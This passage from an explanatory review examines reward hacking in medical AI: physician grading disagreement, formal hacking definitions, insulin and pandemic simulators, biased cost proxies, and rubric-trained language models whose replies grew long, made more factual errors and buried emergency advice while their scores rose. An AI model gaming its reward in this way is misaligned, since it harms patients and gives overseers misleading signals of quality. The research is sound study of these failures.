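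Physicians disagreed mostly in borderline cases. They split 1.9% of the time on replies that met nearly all their criteria, compared with 38.5% for the weakest group of replies. Some of this difference is automatic, because a pass rate near 50% leaves more room for a split, but Borgohain and Mariathas still found an effect after allowing for that. The 16 replies in a training group come from the same model and are often of similar quality, so training relies on the kind of judgement that physicians make least consistently.

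Replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would hardly help. Differences between individual physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their marks, and removing seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, although this explained only a small part of the total disagreement. Real uncertainty in medical knowledge made no difference. So a designer could improve the judgements somewhat by giving judges fuller cases.

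Using a language model as the judge leaves the same problem. GPT-4.1, the official HealthBench grader, agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time. This level of agreement makes it an acceptable substitute for one more physician, but does not show that the model's or the physicians' judgements are correct.

### Whose judgements, and what they cannot see

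All the HealthBench graders were physicians, so the small differences between them don't show whether patients would agree. Physicians are the right people to judge whether a dose is safe, but they are worse placed to judge whether a frightened reader would understand the advice, or whether six more months on dialysis are worth having. Relatives know what happened after the patient came home, though some will also be thinking of the burden on themselves. As with quality weights, the public's claim to be consulted is strongest where it pays for the care. It would be sensible to ask each group only about what it can know. CN-PR and the rubric methods mostly rely on clinicians, or language models standing in for them, to judge everything.

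Pooling the groups would not solve this. Suppose 60% of judges prefer longer survival to greater comfort and 40% prefer the opposite. The Bradley–Terry model then scores longer survival 0.41 higher, and a program that maximises the score will choose it for every patient, including those who prefer comfort. The designer can avoid this by recording each patient's own preference as part of the state, which requires someone to ask the patient.

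Judges also grade before the full outcome is known. A discharge summary ends when the patient leaves, so CN-PR could give a 5 for a good recovery to someone who dies a month later. The clinician who writes the summary is also describing their own or close colleagues' care, and may present it favourably. Physicians who mark chatbot replies know even less about the outcome, since they never learn whether the reader called an ambulance. Hospitals could check sepsis patients' grades against deaths and readmissions over the following months, and grades that did not predict these would make a poor reward.

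## What happens when a proxy is optimised

Grades that predict later deaths and readmissions well can still make a poor reward, because a program that maximises them will behave differently from the doctors whose patients supplied the data. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a program optimises in place of its designers' actual goal. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that worsens results on the actual goal. Over-optimisation is the same failure as it develops during training. The proxy and results on the goal improve together at first, then results on the goal stall or decline while the proxy keeps rising.

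### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is a policy's average return. Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms, but a clinic works just as well. Suppose every patient needs a blood pressure check, a kidney check and an eye check, each worth 1 point of health. A reward that counts only blood pressure and kidneys is safe if the program must do each check for everybody or for nobody. Any plan that scores higher does at least one more of the counted checks, and the eye check is worth no more than that. A reward that counts only blood pressure is hackable. It prefers that check alone to the other two together, although the other two bring twice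 as much health.

Even the safe reward becomes hackable if the program can choose to do a check on only some patients. Checking the blood pressure of 60% of patients scores 0.6. Checking the blood pressure of 50% and the eyes of everyone scores 0.5 but brings 1.5 points of health, compared with 0.6 for the first policy. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a program can choose any randomised policy, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true goal does and useless ones that rank all policies equally. Other unhackable proxies exist if the program must choose from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this last result.

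By this standard almost every medical reward is hackable, so the label does not separate dangerous rewards from harmless ones. A reward counts as hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, even though training might never find it.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy, such as current practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy reaches. Hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy then gets a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition suits medicine better, because the test is whether patients would do worse than they do now. It is also lenient, since a program that achieves only a tenth of the possible improvement would not count as hacking.

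### Why a good correlation does not protect

In an invented set of 1,000 diabetes records, the proxy is the fall in blood sugar after a dose of insulin.

| Dose | Patients | Fall in blood sugar (proxy) | Health (true goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 499 | 0 | 0 |
| Usual | 499 | 1 | 1 |
| Very high | 2 | 2 | −3 |

The correlation between the proxy and health is 0.91, and it would be exactly 1 without the last two patients. A program that maximises the proxy gives everybody the very high dose, and average health drops from 0.49 to −3. A million more records from doctors with the same habits would show the same correlation, because it reflects the doses they usually give rather than the dose the program gives.

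Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how bad the result can be:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. For a policy that always takes an action the base policy takes with probability p, it equals 1/p − 1. Giving everyone the usual dose makes χ² about 1, and the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.62 (the actual gain is 0.97). Giving everyone the very high dose makes χ² 499, and the formula guarantees only that health will fall by no more than 7.1 standard deviations (it actually falls by 6.7). The same correlation is therefore good evidence for giving everyone the usual dose but little use for judging the very high dose. To use the formula, a designer must know r, which requires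 measuring the true goal in at least some patients.

### Insulin and lockdowns in simulation

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine proxies in four simulators, two of which were about health. They trained programs of different sizes on each proxy, then scored the programs on a reward chosen as the true one. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as programs became more capable. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tests, including some in which the true reward fell.

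In one simulation, a program adjusts the insulin of a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes. The proxy was the risk of dangerous blood sugar levels, and the true reward was the cost of treatment, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Larger programs reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. Pan and colleagues argue that a patient with little money might prefer the cheapest plan, but many other patients would want the lower risk that the program gave them.

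The pandemic simulator has a similar ambiguity. It models Covid-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas, and each day the program tightens, loosens or keeps the restrictions on social contact. The proxy covered public health and the economy but omitted political cost. Larger programs imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. An epidemiologist could reasonably call that a success, but the true reward was lower because it included political cost, and the public might not tolerate restrictions before hospitals were visibly under strain.

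In four of the five failures, including the pandemic one, behaviour changed suddenly and the true reward dropped sharply once programs passed a certain size. The change in behaviour was sudden whatever one takes the true goal to be. A hospital could test a small version of such a program, see nothing wrong, and then install a larger version that behaves quite differently.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same two simulators but reversed the roles in the diabetes simulator, so that the patient's health was the true reward and the proxy put the cost of insulin first. Their base policies imitated a standard insulin controller for diabetes and a mixture of real and hand-written strategies for the pandemic. They then tried two penalties for departing from the base policy, one for unusual actions and one for reaching unusual situations. The table gives the true reward with the best version of each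 penalty.

| Training | Diabetes (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy alone | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy with penalty on unusual actions | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Proxy with penalty on unusual situations | −47.6 | −10.24 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Optimising the proxy alone made the diabetic patient's result about eight times as bad. Penalising unusual actions prevented that damage but gave essentially no improvement over the base policy. Penalising unusual situations achieved 86% of the possible improvement in the diabetes case and 21% in the pandemic case.

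The difference arises because small changes add up. A program that gives slightly less insulin than usual every five minutes looks normal at each decision, but after many decisions the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. The same could happen with sepsis programs that have to keep each dose close to what doctors give, since a limit on single doses does not limit their combined effect on the patient.

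These results overstate how well the remedy works, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward. When they penalised unusual situations and actions in the diabetes simulator, the weakest penalty they tried gave a true reward of −164.0 and the strongest gave −113.3, both worse than the base policy. Someone who could not measure the patient's health would have had little way to know which strength to use.

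### When cost stood for need

The best-documented medical case of a bad proxy in real use involves a prediction score rather than reinforcement learning. American health systems run care-management programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. To choose patients, many used commercial software that predicted how much each person's care would cost the following year. Cost seemed a sensible proxy for need because sick people generally use more care.

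Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such score in *Science* in 2019, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients with the top 3% of scores forward for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). The score did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients incurred about $1,800 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. So a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

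The researchers estimated that if equally sick patients had an equal chance of selection, the Black share of those selected would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers found that a target combining health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84%.

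The software predicted cost accurately and did not exploit the proxy. The harm came from using that prediction to decide who needed help. More data or a better algorithm would have predicted cost more precisely without fixing the problem. The replacement also has weaknesses, since a count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, and people with poor access to care are more likely to have undiagnosed conditions.

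A program that learned from its own decisions could make such an error grow. Zhao points out that giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit recorded for that group, which then seems to justify giving it even less.

### Hospitals and readmission penalties

People also respond to targets. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals where more patients than expected return within 30 days of discharge. The programme began with heart failure, heart attacks and pneumonia, and the largest penalty is now 3% of a hospital's Medicare payments. A hospital can reduce readmissions by preparing patients better for going home, but also by treating returning patients in the emergency department or keeping them "under observation", which does not count as an admission. Patients who die at home without returning to hospital don't count as readmissions either.

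Readmissions fell, but researchers disagree about whether deaths rose as a result. In a 2018 paper in *JAMA*, Wadhera and colleagues studied 8.3 million hospital stays. For heart failure, the death rate in the 30 days after discharge was already rising before the programme, by 0.27 percentage points from one period to the next. It rose by 0.49 points after the government announced the penalties and by another 0.52 after they took effect. Deaths after pneumonia also rose faster than before, while deaths after heart attacks did not. Most of the increase was among patients who died without returning to hospital, as one would expect if hospitals had become too reluctant to readmit people.

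Khera and colleagues, in *JAMA Network Open* the same year, also found that deaths after discharge for heart failure had been rising before the programme, but they found no change in the trend when it was announced or when it began. Fewer patients were dying in hospital, so some who would previously have died there may have died after discharge instead. Wadhera's own study supports this reading. When the researchers counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead of 30 days of discharge, the penalties had no significant link with mortality for any of the three conditions.

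The evidence that the penalties increased deaths is therefore weak, though they may still have harmed some patients. The loophole for deaths at home is easier to establish, and counting such a death as at least as bad as a readmission would close it. The Medicaid program by Basu and colleagues needs the same correction.

### Higher scores, worse answers

The argument for learned reward models ends with the claim that a program which maximises the model's score gets results that experts would endorse. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how this breaks down. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimised answers against a small model and tracked the large model's score. When they picked the best of many sampled answers, that score followed the curve

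R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original language model, and α and β depend on the small reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10, while the small model's own score keeps climbing. Reinforcement learning produced a curve of similar shape. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave a higher peak.

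*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the cause with the formula r = αq + (1 − α)s. Here r is the reward, q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is an irrelevant feature that judges happened to reward, and α (unrelated to Gao's) is the share of the reward that tracks quality. Suppose α is 0.7 and s is the length of the answer, with both q and s running from 0 to 1. The shortest possible answer, with a quality of 0.9, scores 0.63, while the longest, with a quality of only 0.6, scores 0.72.

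Medical language models trained on rubrics have the same problem with length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) trained a small open model on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score on the detailed criteria, which resemble the training rubrics, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria that groups of physicians had agreed on, and that were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These include whether the reply states clearly that the reader needs emergency care.

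The trained model's replies were four times as long as the untrained model's. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, it replied with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in a long reply. The researchers found the incentive for this behaviour by editing 300 of the untrained model's answers. Naming one more relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, but deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as harmless rewording changed it.

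A weak grader makes this worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weak grader and checked the grader's marks against a panel of three stronger models. Of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit, the panel unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. Typically, the grader had accepted an answer that met only half of a criterion or merely implied what it required. With a stronger grader, the panel rejected between 15% and 21% throughout training.

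Better grading did not solve the problem. Judges who had the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics explain a lot of this, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out.

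The training led to more factual errors, which nobody wants, even if some readers do want a fuller answer. It could be defended on the grounds that the original answers were short and cautious and missed most of what the detailed criteria asked for. These results also weaken earlier evidence for rubric rewards, because Gunjal and colleagues measured their gains with HealthBench's detailed criteria, the same kind of score that rose here while the answers got worse.

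So the claim about experts is not true in general, at least for rubrics that add up points, though it can hold in particular cases. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of training improved creative and other writing on the held-out measure, and the researchers do not know why.

### Which remedies work

Trainers usually try to keep a model close to its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports something similar for medical answers, where a penalty strong enough to restore the physicians' score also stopped the model from learning. Laidlaw and colleagues had a little more success with a general chatbot. Without a penalty,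 the score from their stand-in for human judges fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best KL penalty it rose to 16.81, and with a χ² penalty, which punishes very unusual answers more heavily, it rose to 16.94. But the best χ² version beat the original chatbot in only about 53% of comparisons, so the penalty mostly kept the chatbot from getting worse.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that training the same model to imitate good answers from the rubric dataset, without any reward, raised the physicians' score to 66.3 and the HealthBench score by about 9 points, but lowered its score on medical exam questions from 65.2 to 59.5.

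Changing how the rubric adds up points partly helped. The researchers grouped related criteria, gave credit only if a reply met every criterion in a group, and added conditions that cancel the credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Shortening the replies by 42% without regrouping the criteria raised it only to 27.1, so length alone was not the cause.

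An ensemble combines several reward models, in the hope that a program cannot fool all of them at once. If three graders each wrongly accept an answer 10% of the time, all three will accept it only 0.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they make the same mistakes. The evidence suggests that graders share many of their mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the various types of error in nearly the same proportions. Eisenstein and colleagues studied ensembles directly and concluded that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. An ensemble also cannot correct a fault in the rubric that all its members follow.

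Fresh judgements address the cause more directly, because experts see what the program does after training has changed it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a designer's proxy, collect comparisons between its results and those of a reference policy, learn a correction to the proxy, and repeat. Their method mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the judges disliked. In the diabetes and pandemic simulators, it matched or beat every alternative they tried and needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

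The judges in these tests were simulated, though, and their preferences came from the true reward with some random error. Real doctors would have to compare long courses of insulin treatment without knowing the true reward, and might well miss a slow drift in blood sugar. In the diabetes simulator, training for longer on the corrected reward also eventually made the results worse again, so a hospital would need to keep collecting judgements for as long as it trained the program. One round of comparisons would be enough to reject the very high dose in the insulin example above, but somebody would first have to give that dose to patients or simulate its effects correctly.

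Automatic warnings are less reliable. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a program's actions with those of a trusted policy. On the pandemic policies, three detectors scored between 45% and 88%, where 50% is guessing, and the one that did best there scored only 57% on one of the traffic tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had better results with a signal from the language model, which measures how much its answers would change if it could see the rubric. The signal peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's highest scores, so trainers could use it to decide when to stop, but not to find out that the rubric was wrong.

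The most useful safeguard is an outcome that the designers measure but keep out of training. Both rubric studies used one to find damage that the training reward alone would have hidden. The check also has to come early, because in a repeat of the medical experiment the physicians' score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps. The held-out outcome must also measure something different from the reward, since the panel of stronger judges still preferred the worse answers whenever it used the same rubric. If designers repeatedly choose the version of a program that does best on a held-out measure, that measure gradually becomes another proxy.

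For treatment programs, patients' later deaths, readmissions and disability can serve as the held-out outcome. The rubric studies had no comparable outcome, because language models did the grading even when physicians had written the criteria.
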